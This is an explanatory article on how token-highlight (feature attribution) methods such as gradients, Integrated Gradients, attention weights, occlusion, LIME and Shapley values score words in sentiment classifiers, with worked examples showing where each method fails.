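# Highlighting influential words to explain text classifiers: how it works and why it cannot state abstract reasons

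## What a highlight explanation is

A highlight explanation shows which words of a text influenced the output of a machine-learning model. A method computes a score for each word, and a display colours the words by score, more strongly where the influence was larger. Researchers also use names such as feature attribution, input feature explanation and heat map for roughly the same thing. Highlight explanations are part of interpretability research, which tries to present what a model does in terms people can understand. Many demonstrations use sentiment classifiers, which sort reviews into positive and negative. These are convenient examples because most people can judge which words in a film review ought to matter.

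### From a sentence to a probability

A neural network computes with numbers, so the text has to change form first. A tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token then gets a vector, a list of numbers that stands for it. In the sentiment network of Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, these vectors start out random and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. The network combines the token vectors into a vector for the whole text, and a final matrix turns that into one number per class, the logit. A function known as softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities:

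p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here x is the text, c is a class, and the sum runs over all classes, so the probabilities add up to 1. With a logit of 1.5 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18.

This procedure leaves no readable record of which words influenced the answer. Earlier systems were easier to check, because anyone could look at the points they gave each word. According to *Deeply Moving*, Stanford NLP's web page for Socher's network, most of them gave positive points to positive words and negative points to negative words, then summed the points. This method has trouble with a sentence like "This movie was actually neither that funny, nor super witty", which is negative even though "funny" and "witty" both earn positive points. A network that builds up the meaning of whole phrases can get this right, but it doesn't produce a list of points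 per word. A highlight explanation supplies such a list for a model that did not reach its answer by adding up points, and much of the difficulty with highlights comes from this mismatch.

### The definition

The formal definition is short. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of explanation methods for text models, write the explanation as a function:

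E(x, c): I^d → R^d

The input x has d tokens, each taking a value from the set I, and c is the class to explain. A highlight explanation consists of d real numbers, one score for each token. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes these scores as a list (a_1, …, a_n), where a_i is the estimated importance of token i to the prediction. Some methods allow negative scores for tokens that lowered the output, and others give only the size of the influence.

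The function takes one text at a time, and its scores apply only to that text. The word "best" may get a high score in one review and a low score in the next. Learning how the model treats "best" in general would require collecting many explanations and finding a way to summarise them.

A highlight also explains a single output number, the class score. A classifier with six classes has six scores, each with its own highlight. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with *Interpreto*, a software library for explaining language models. They give an emotion classifier the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" and compute scores for sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise separately. The model predicts joy, and "thrilled" has most of the influence on that score.

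Computing a highlight also requires choosing whether the class score is the probability or the logit. The library uses logits by default because softmax makes each class's probability depend on the logits of all classes, so the probability of "positive" can rise only because the logit for "negative" fell. A highlight computed from the probability therefore mixes evidence for one class with evidence against the others.

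The restriction to one number is more limiting when a model writes text instead of choosing a class. Each token it produces is a separate prediction, so a full explanation is a table with a row of scores for each one. The library handles this by letting the user click on one output token at a time. In an example with a small language model, the user selects the output word "models", and the most influential input word is "language". Madsen and colleagues caution that repeating the explanation at each step may miss how the steps depend on one another.

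Finally, each score attaches to a position in the input. The function has d slots, and the text fills all of them, so there is no slot for a word the reviewer omitted or for a property of the review as a whole. Users can merge pieces of words into whole words, as Poché and colleagues do by default because fragments are hard to read, or merge words into sentences, but each score still applies to a stretch of the text.

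The notation E(x, c) does not show that measuring a token's contribution requires comparing the text with a version in which the token is absent or uninformative. Language offers no obvious candidate for that version. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, review the main families of scoring methods and conclude that none is free of assumptions. Each defines "importance" through choices such as the baseline (the uninformative input against which it measures influence), so methods based on different choices can rank the same words differently. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat attribution narrowly, as splitting one prediction into contributions, and explanation as a wider category that also includes examples, rules and concepts.

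### Three reviews

Researchers most often show all this on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a dataset that Socher and colleagues built for their network. They started from 10,662 excerpts of reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes, half of them positive. A parser, a program that finds the grammatical structure of a sentence, split these into 11,855 sentences and then into 215,154 distinct phrases. Three human judges rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions, from very negative to very positive. They saw the phrases in random order so that neighbouring phrases would not influence their ratings.

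Human readers rated most short phrases from reviews as neutral, and strong sentiment often built up only in longer ones. This matters when a method colours single words.

Many experiments use SST-2, a two-class version that drops the neutral items. The copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, has 67,349 training entries. The treebank has far fewer sentences, so most of these entries must be fragments, such as "of saucy", which is labeled positive.

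Madsen and colleagues explain nearly every method in their survey with the same three examples:

| Text | Correct class | Model's probability for the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| the year 's best and most unpredictable comedy | positive | 0.91 |
| we never feel anything for these characters | negative | 0.95 |
| handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama | negative | 0.18 |

The space in "year 's" appears because the tokenizer treats "'s" as a separate token. The first text has eight tokens, so it would get eight scores. The second would get seven and the third five.

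In the third example, the model is wrong. It gives the correct class, "negative", a probability of 0.18, which leaves 0.82 for "positive". A highlight is meant to show whether, for example, "handsome" outweighed "unfulfilling", but the person asking must first choose a class. The usual choices are the predicted class and the correct class, which differ here. Scores for "positive" are about the mistake the model made, while scores for "negative" are about the answer it should have given. The survey's illustrations use "positive".

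Madsen and colleagues label the coloured versions of the three sentences fictive or hypothetical, and they name no model as the source of the probabilities. The pictures show what each method's output looks like, but they are not evidence of how any classifier treats the word "handsome".

Real highlights are less tidy, and different methods can highlight different words. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compares several methods on a sentiment task. Integrated Gradients, which uses the model's derivatives, gave high scores to "wonderful" and "engaging" in a positive review. Attention rollout, which uses the weights a model applies when mixing information between tokens, often gave high scores to punctuation, very common words and a technical marker that the reviewer didn't write. Methods also disagree on large language models. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only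 LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), one method applied to a Llama model ranked "engrossing" and "never boring" among the top tenth of tokens in a positive review, while the other methods highlighted those cues less consistently.

### Looking right and being right

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* concludes that Integrated Gradients gives the clearer and more intuitive explanations of sentiment. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on "wonderful". The model may have relied on the technical marker, in which case the less intuitive highlight was more accurate.

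Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was correct. Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes describes the model's reasoning. If that explanation is convincing but false, it may be worse than giving the judge no explanation.

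Highlights can help people even when they contain no information about which tokens the model used. The same paper illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a system colours random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will trust the nicer-looking highlights, so they will accept the right answers more often and do better at their task, even though every score is random. Sun treats helpfulness as a separate quality, utility, alongside the other two.

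Asking people to grade faithfulness directly fails because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that perfect faithfulness is possible. Any explanation short enough to read must leave something out, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness, perhaps for a particular task or kind of input. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

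### Where highlights sit among explanations

A highlight is a local explanation, which covers one prediction, whereas a global explanation covers the whole model. *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (Choudhary, Chatterjee and Saha, 2022) names decision trees and linear regression as models that people can understand globally, by reading the splits in the tree or the weights in the formula. This becomes hard with many features, and a modern language model is far too complex to understand this way. Madsen and colleagues add an intermediate level called class explanations, which summarise how a model treats one class, for example by the film genres that matter for that class.

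Most highlights are also post-hoc, meaning they are produced after training, without changing the model. The alternative is to design the model to be interpretable. Post-hoc methods cannot lower the model's accuracy, and investigators can use them to explain a harmful decision after it has been made. Critics reply that a model that was not designed to be explained may have no simple explanation, and that a post-hoc method will produce one anyway.

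Designing a model to be interpretable doesn't guarantee that it is, either. Attention, the mechanism behind the rollout scores above, was once treated as a built-in explanation because its weights seem to show which words the model relies on. Several later papers tested that idea and reached contradictory conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking.

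Highlights are popular in large part because they are convenient. Every text already has tokens, so nobody has to define a list of relevant properties or collect extra labels first, and readers already know the words. Many scoring methods need only the classifier's outputs, and others need its gradients, which almost any neural network can provide. Poché and colleagues estimate that a typical explanation takes 10 to 100 runs of the model or 5 to 20 gradient computations, all within seconds.

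The reliance on tokens may also be the main weakness. Madsen and colleagues argue that a highlight is limited in how abstractly it can explain a prediction, because it must refer to specific tokens. In their view, it can colour "never", "feel" and "characters", but it cannot state that the film's characters leave the audience cold. We still need to examine whether that limit is real and whether better scores could remove it.

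## Scoring words from inside the model: gradients and attention

Many scoring methods need access to the inside of the network. The software that trains a network can already compute the gradient, which is how fast an output would change if a given number in the network changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights. Highlighting uses the gradient with respect to the token vectors and keeps the weights fixed.

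### The plain gradient

Let f_c be the class score for class c, and let x_i now stand for the vector of token i in a text of n tokens. The gradient for token i is

g_i = ∇_{x_i} f_c(x_1, …, x_n)

A token's gradient has one component for each component of the token's vector, often several hundred, and each gives the slope of the class score along that component. To get a single score for the token, researchers often take the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared components. Some use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, or the mean.

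Madsen and colleagues point out that a norm is never negative, so it cannot separate tokens that raised the class score from tokens that lowered it. For example, the model wrongly classified "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" as positive. Suppose that token vectors have only two components, that the gradient of the "positive" score is (0.3, −0.4) at both "handsome" and "unfulfilling", and that the two words have the vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) respectively. The first vector points roughly in the direction that raises the score, and the second points the opposite way. But the gradient has length 0.5 at both positions, so both words get the same colour. The mean of the gradient's components keeps a sign, but here it is −0.05 for both words, with the positive and negative components largely cancelling.

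Losing the sign matters less to someone who only wants to know which words control the output. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial tokens that determined the correct class and checked whether each method ranked them at the top. For BERT, a language model that researchers often turn into a classifier, the L2 norm of the gradients found 87% to 100% of the planted tokens, depending on the dataset and the kind of cue, while the mean found 34% to 46%.

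### Gradient times input

The usual way to recover the sign is to take the dot product of the gradient and the token's own vector:

s_i = g_i · x_i

In the example above, "handsome" now gets 0.7 and "unfulfilling" gets −0.7. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) distinguish sensitivity from saliency. The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input changed, while gradient times input measures saliency by estimating the effect of the word that is there. A model can be very sensitive to changes at a position where the current word contributes little.

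If the class score is a weighted sum of the inputs, gradient times input gives each token's exact contribution, like the points in older sentiment systems. For any other model it is an approximation, because it assumes that the slope at the actual text stays the same all the way down to a vector of zeros. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the method implicitly compares every input with zero. Madsen and colleagues also report the objection that multiplying by the token vector may make the explanation less faithful, because that vector is not directly a property of how the model responds.

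### Two positive words

The assumption of a constant slope can fail badly even in a tiny model. Let x1 be 1 if a review contains "wonderful" and 0 if it doesn't, let x2 do the same for "engaging", and let the class score for "positive" be

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

A classifier might give a text the full score for one positive word, so that a second adds nothing. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network that computes this function to illustrate saturation, in which an output has reached its maximum and increasing the inputs no longer changes it.

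With both words present, x1 + x2 is 2, well above the ceiling of 1. A slight change to either input leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are 0. Gradient times input is therefore 0 × 1 = 0 for each word, and neither is highlighted, although the two words are the only reason for the positive score.

The output of a real classifier also flattens when the classifier is confident. In a two-class model that turns a single logit z into a probability p, the gradient of p equals the gradient of z multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when the model is undecided (p = 0.5) and about 0.08 for a review with p = 0.91. It scales every token's gradient by the same proportion, so the ranking within one review doesn't change, but scores are hard to compare across reviews.

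### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients to deal with flat regions. The method moves in a straight line from an uninformative baseline b to the actual input, computes the gradient along the way, averages it, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

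Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For text, the formula gives one number for each component of a token's vector, and the sum of these numbers is the token's signed score.

For the two-word function, let the baseline be a blank text, (0, 0). The line from there to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), where the function equals min(1, 2α). The slope with respect to x1 is 1 until α reaches one half, where the output levels off, and 0 after that. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in x1, 1 − 0, gives "wonderful" a score of 0.5. The same calculation gives "engaging" 0.5.

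The two scores add up to 1, which is the class score for the full review minus the class score for the blank one. This property is called completeness:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = f(x) − f(b)

Completeness also helps check the calculation, because software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of steps, and too few steps give the wrong total. With five steps, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the slope is 1 twice and 0 three times, so each word gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise adding steps if it is further off.

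They also used the method to find faults in a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The scores showed that the model used sensible cues, such as "how many" for a number, but also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

Completeness fixes the total of the scores but not how that total is divided among the words. Suppose the path adds "wonderful" first and then "engaging", rather than both gradually. The class score reaches 1 after the first word, so "wonderful" gets 1 and "engaging" gets 0, and completeness still holds. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles. They argued that among methods that follow a single path, only Integrated Gradients always does this. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023)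 reports that later work found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness. It also proves, for each of four sets of axioms, that Integrated Gradients is the only method within a certain class that satisfies the set. The mathematical case for the method therefore depends on how well the axioms can be justified.

The way Integrated Gradients divides credit can also look odd. For the function min(x1, x2), with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, it gives all the credit to x1 because x1 is the smaller value along the whole line from the baseline to the inputs. x2 gets none, although the output would be 0 without it. Averaging over both orders of adding the inputs gives each of them half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues mention this case and call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

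Shrikumar and colleagues address saturation differently. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares the value of every unit in the network with its value at a reference input, then passes these differences back to the input in a single sweep. It also gives 0.5 to each word in the two-word example. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT, unlike gradients, can produce different scores for two networks that compute exactly the same function, because its rules depend on how the network is built.

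### What counts as a blank text

The scores above depend on the decision to compare the review with (0, 0). Other baselines give other scores for the same review and the same model:

| Baseline (x1, x2) | Class score at the baseline | Score for "wonderful" | Score for "engaging" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

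Completeness holds in every row. In the second row, the baseline already contains half of "wonderful", and the two words no longer get equal scores. In the third, the baseline already has the full class score, so there is nothing left to divide between the words. These differences are not errors, because each row measures what the words added to a different baseline.

For images, a black picture is a fairly natural baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend replacing each token's vector with zeros, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors. They acknowledge that a row of zero vectors isn't a valid text. Other options include the average of all token vectors, the vector of the padding token that fills up short texts, and the vector of the mask token that some models use for hidden words.

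The choice of baseline has large effects in practice. Bastings and colleagues used the planted-token test on BERT to compare three baselines for Integrated Gradients on logits. When a single token gave away the class in SST-2's short sentences, the padding baseline found it 79% of the time, against 71% for the mask token and 29% for zeros. On IMDB's much longer film reviews, the padding baseline did worst, at 28%, while the mask token reached 99%. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

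Switching between logits and probabilities also changed the results for Integrated Gradients, but hardly mattered for the simpler gradient methods. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p). The simpler methods use the gradient at a single point, where this factor scales all tokens equally. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path, and the factor changes along the way, so using probabilities gives more weight to the steps where the model is undecided.

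Some variants change the path instead. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) reviews two of them before applying the standard method to a classifier of goal-directed language. Sequential Integrated Gradients handles one word at a time, moving it from a mask token to its actual vector while the other words stay in place. This loses completeness. In the two-word function, adding "wonderful" changes nothing when "engaging" is already present, and vice versa, so both words get 0 again. Discretized Integrated Gradients follows a bent path that stays closer to the vectors of real words. It keeps completeness but takes more computation and, according to Aghababaei and colleagues, brings no consistent improvement on RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT.

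These differences can make a highlight useless for answering a user's question. Bastings and colleagues show an SST-2 sentence containing the name "eastwood". On the same BERT model, the L2 norm of the gradient ranks "eastwood" highest, gradient times input ranks it lowest, and Integrated Gradients ranks it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the model associates certain names with good reviews would not know which ranking to believe.

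### Attention weights as a highlight

Attention seems to avoid all these choices, because the model computes a weight for each token anyway. In the classifiers at the centre of the debate, a network called a BiLSTM reads the text in both directions and produces a vector h_i at each token. The attention layer computes a number e_i from each of these vectors, turns the numbers into weights, and forms a weighted average v:

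α_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_k exp(e_k)

v = Σ_i α_i h_i

The network makes its prediction from the weighted average v, and the highlight colours each token by its weight α_i. The weights are all positive and add up to 1, so they can't show that a word counted against the prediction. These classifiers also compute every class score from the same v, so the highlight for "positive" would be identical to the highlight for "negative".

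By early 2019, researchers often presented such weights as explanations. That February, in *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two things they thought should be true if the weights were explanations: the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

Neither held consistently. On sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged about 0.4, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.69 for a simpler model whose word vectors contained no information about neighbouring words. Jain and Wallace then searched for alternative weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original attention was on "waste" in "what a waste of time". They found weights that put the attention on "was" instead,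 and the model's output stayed at 0.01. They suggest this is probably because the vector at each token in a BiLSTM already contains information from the rest of the text, so a weight on "was" isn't necessarily about the word "was".

Shifting the attention did change the prediction when a few words were decisive, as in hospital notes of patients with diabetes. In June, Serrano and Smith reached a similar but milder conclusion in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), after altering the attention weights of trained text classifiers. They wrote that attention "noisily predicts" which parts of the input matter but is not a fail-safe indicator.

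Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in August with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights, which Jain and Wallace had found by detaching attention from the network that produced it and searching separately for each review. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the model outputs a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same answer. Finding such weights doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention only needs to provide *an* explanation, so the existence of another one does not make it false.

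Their experiments gave some support to both sides. They first forced all weights to be equal. On the Stanford sentences, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on the positive class, fell only from 0.831 to 0.822. The learned attention weights therefore added little there, which made the dataset a poor test case. They then trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. On the Stanford sentences, this model had an F1 score of 0.823 with very different weights. A single trained model can therefore reach the same answers while highlighting different words, which confirms the original worry.

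However, the alternative, adversarial weights were less useful to another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave different sets of weights to a simple model that handles each word separately. On IMDb, its F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original attention weights, and only 0.700 with the adversarial weights. The original weights evidently picked out words useful for judging sentiment. This is good evidence that attention learns something meaningful, but weaker evidence that the first model relied on those words in a given prediction.

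The two sides were partly using different definitions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention may serve as a plausible explanation, but their results should worry anyone who wants the one faithful explanation. Bastings and Filippova argued in 2020 that a developer who wants to know which words mattered has no reason to use attention. Attention describes one stage of the computation, whereas gradients cover the whole path from input to output and take about one extra line of code. Bastings and Filippova also cite work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to put little attention on tokens that the models demonstrably relied on.

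That argument has largely held up for raw attention weights, though researchers never fully agreed. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still presents attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, and checks it by removing the sentences with the highest weights. Recent scoring methods more often combine attention with gradients.

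### Contrast-CAT: other reviews as the baseline

*Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) introduces such a method for transformer classifiers like BERT. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer holds a vector, called an activation, at every token position. Earlier methods multiplied activations by gradients, and Han and colleagues argue that this lets in features unrelated to the class. In their example, the review "It is very slow," an earlier method called AttCAT failed to highlight "slow" as a reason for the negative prediction.

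Contrast-CAT takes in the review, the class to explain, and a stored set of 30 reference texts for each class. The references come from the training data, and the model gives each of them a score below 0.001 for the class in question. For each reference, the score for token i is

I_i = Σ_ℓ a_i^ℓ × [∇_{A_i^ℓ} f_c · (A_i^ℓ − R_i^ℓ)]

where ℓ runs over the layers, A is the activation from the review, R is the activation at the same position in the reference, and a is the average attention to the token. The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the review shares with texts outside the class. This is gradient times input with two changes: it works on activations in every layer, and real texts replace the zero baseline.

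The method then deletes the top-ranked tokens in each highlight one at a time, records how far the class probability falls, and keeps only the highlights whose average drop is at least one standard deviation above the mean. It averages the remaining highlights to get the final scores.

The choice of references matters. Han and colleagues got worse scores with random references, or with references from the same class as the review, than with contrasting ones. Their comparison with other methods is harder to interpret. Contrast-CAT did better than the others on tests that delete highly ranked tokens and measure the fall in probability, but its filter selects highlights by nearly the same measure. Contrast-CAT also computes gradients only at the review itself, so a completely flat class score would still produce zeros.

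### HETA and Grad-ELLM: explaining the next token

A generative language model can also act as a classifier. The user gives it a review with an instruction to judge the sentiment, and the model outputs "Positive" or "Negative" as its next token. The class score is the logit or log-probability of that token. The words of the instruction also receive scores because they are part of the input.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, address two flaws described above, namely that gradients can vanish where larger changes would matter and that attention weights alone don't measure influence. HETA takes in the text and a target token, and computes

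score_i = M_i × (β S_i + γ I_i)

M_i is the share of attention that flows from token i through the layers to the target position, adjusted for the size of the vectors it carries. S_i uses second derivatives to measure curvature, or how fast the gradient changes. I_i measures how much masking token i changes the model's predicted distribution over next tokens. The user sets the weights β and γ.

The Hessian, the full table of second derivatives, would have about 168 billion entries for 100 tokens with 4,096 components each. HETA therefore estimates the values it uses from products of the Hessian with random vectors.

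The curvature term helps where the slope is zero at one point but changes nearby, but it doesn't solve saturation in general. In the two-word example, the function is flat all around (1, 1), so the curvature is also zero, and hiding either word leaves the output at 1. HETA would therefore give both words 0. Its scores are also never negative, so a word that lowered the score for "Positive" can get the same HETA score as one that raised it. The main experiments of Pramanik and colleagues are on question answering and text continuation, so it is unclear how well the method works on sentiment.

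Grad-ELLM, from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, is simpler. It takes in the text and the logit of the next token, for example "Negative". In each chosen layer, the attention output at the last position is a weighted sum of vectors, one from each token. The method computes the gradient w of the logit with respect to that output, and scores token i as

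H_i = max(0, Σ_j w_j λ_i v_ij)

where v_i is the vector that token i contributes, j runs over its components, and λ_i is the token's attention weight. It then combines the scores from the chosen layers. The gradient supplies what raw attention lacks, a connection to the particular output being explained.

Grad-ELLM also adjusts the attention weights. The usual softmax tends to put nearly all the weight on a few tokens, so the method rescales the underlying similarities to a 0–1 range, which spreads the scores over more of the text. In the paper's own faithfulness tests, Grad-ELLM was strong on one measure, and no method dominated on the other.

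The maximum with 0 in the formula discards evidence against the model's answer. If the model answers "Negative" to "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", and "handsome" lowered the logit for that answer in every layer, the word gets a score of 0, so a reader could not tell it apart from a word that had no effect.

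## Scoring words by removing them: occlusion, LIME, SHAP and Anchors

A gradient measures how the class score responds to a slight change in a word's vector. Another family of methods hides whole words, runs the model again on what is left, and turns the changes in the class score into token scores. These methods need only the model's outputs, so they also work when the model's weights are secret. They differ in which words they hide together and how they combine the results.

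Let v(S) be the class score when only the words in the set S are visible. For the two-word function from the last section, min(1, x1 + x2), v is 0 when neither word is visible and 1 when "wonderful", "engaging" or both are visible.

### Occlusion

Occlusion hides one word at a time and records how far the class score drops:

s_i = v(all words) − v(all words except i)

Scoring a text of d words takes d + 1 runs of the model. A negative score means that removing the word raised the class score.

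Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied this idea to three networks trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They scored each word by the relative change in loss when it was erased, (L without the word − L) / L, where L is −log p for the correct class. They then averaged the scores over all test sentences containing the word. In their most accurate network, "masterpiece" had the highest score, 104, meaning that erasing it added 104 times the original loss on average. Scores can be this large because the denominator, L, is close to zero when the model is confident.

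The negative scores helped Li and colleagues find out why the network made mistakes. The sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" is negative, and erasing "revelatory" removed 90% of the loss. In the positive sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", the misleading word was "skip".

Occlusion fails on the two-word function because it never hides both words together. Hiding "wonderful" leaves "engaging", which is enough for the full score, so "wonderful" gets 1 − 1 = 0. "Engaging" gets 0 for the same reason. Plain gradients gave the same scores, even though occlusion removes each word entirely. This problem is probably not rare, since reviewers often praise a film in several ways.

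### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, hides many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with the following procedure:

1. Represent the text as a list of ones, one for each distinct word.
2. Make thousands of copies, each with a random number of randomly chosen words switched to 0, and remove those words from the text.
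3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original text x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Choose at most K words, and fit a linear function g(z) = w_0 + Σ w_i z_i that makes Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

The coefficients w_i are the token scores. At most K words get a score, which keeps the highlight short. Ribeiro and colleagues chose these words with Lasso, which pushes small coefficients to zero. Their version treats a text as a bag of words, ignoring order, so a word that appears twice is removed from both places and gets a single score.

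The two-word function has only four possible copies. With equal weights, the best linear fit gives each word 0.5, with an intercept of 0.25. Both words now get credit because the fit includes the blank text, where the class score drops. But the fit predicts 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.25 for the full text, where the true value is 1. LIME's scores don't have to satisfy completeness.

The weights also change the scores. Suppose the full text has weight 1, the two one-word copies have 0.5 each, and the blank text has 0.1. Each word's score falls from 0.5 to 0.2. As the weight of the blank text approaches zero, both scores do too, and LIME gives the same answer as occlusion. The choice of σ therefore partly determines whether the highlight shows two influential words or none, and nothing in the model determines the right value.

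Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers of book and DVD reviews. They limited the classifiers to using at most ten words from each review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found over 90% of those words. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where changing a single word often had no effect on the prediction.

Random sampling can also cause two runs on the same review to highlight different words. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrated several sources of this uncertainty in LIME. According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), LIME remains popular because it works on any model and is faster than computing exact Shapley values.

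### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In a highlight, the players are words and the payoff is the class score. Imagine starting from a blank text and adding the words one by one in a random order. Each word gets credit for the change in the class score when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the standard formula, which in the notation used here is

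φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

F is the set of all d words and |S| is the number of words in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The second bracket is the credit word i gets in those orders.

The words "wonderful" and "engaging" can be added in two orders. If "wonderful" comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and "engaging" adds nothing. In the other order, "engaging" accounts for the whole increase. Each word's Shapley value is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and the two values add up to the full class score.

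Lundberg and Lee set three requirements for additive scores of this kind. The scores must satisfy completeness, and a word missing from the text must score 0. The scores must also be consistent, meaning that if the model changes so that a word's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other words are present, the word's score must not fall. Only Shapley values meet all three requirements.

That result holds only for a fixed way of hiding words. Replacing hidden words with a mask token and deleting them give different functions v, so the same review and model have two sets of Shapley values. Each set is unique for its v, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either one.

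### The cost of trying every subset

The formula uses the class score for every subset of the words, so d words require 2^d runs of the model. The eight tokens of "the year 's best and most unpredictable comedy" require 256 runs, twenty tokens require about a million, and the 179 tokens of an average IMDb review would require about 8 × 10^53. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which uses Shapley values to explain how language models read financial text, lists this amount of computation as a notable limitation. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) reports that recent methods for scoring tokens this way rely on approximation.

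One approximation samples some of the orders and averages the credit over them. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, fits a linear function as LIME does, but replaces LIME's distance weights with

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the blank text and the full text, so the linear function has to match the model exactly at both. For a text of eight tokens, a copy with one token visible has a weight of 0.125, and so does a copy with one token hidden. A copy with four visible tokens has a weight of only 0.00625. As *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains, the effect of a single token is easiest to see in very small and very large subsets.

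If the fit includes every subset, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The table compares it with the equally weighted fit on the two-word function:

| Visible words | Class score | Equally weighted fit | Kernel SHAP fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "wonderful" | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "engaging" | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

Both fits give each word 0.5. Kernel SHAP gets the total right but is further off than the other fit when only one word is visible. No linear function can match all four rows, because the second word adds nothing once the first is there.

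Fitting the scores to every subset would still take 2^d runs, so the method reduces the number by using only a sample of subsets. Lundberg and Lee found that fitting all the scores together takes fewer runs than estimating each separately to reach similar accuracy.

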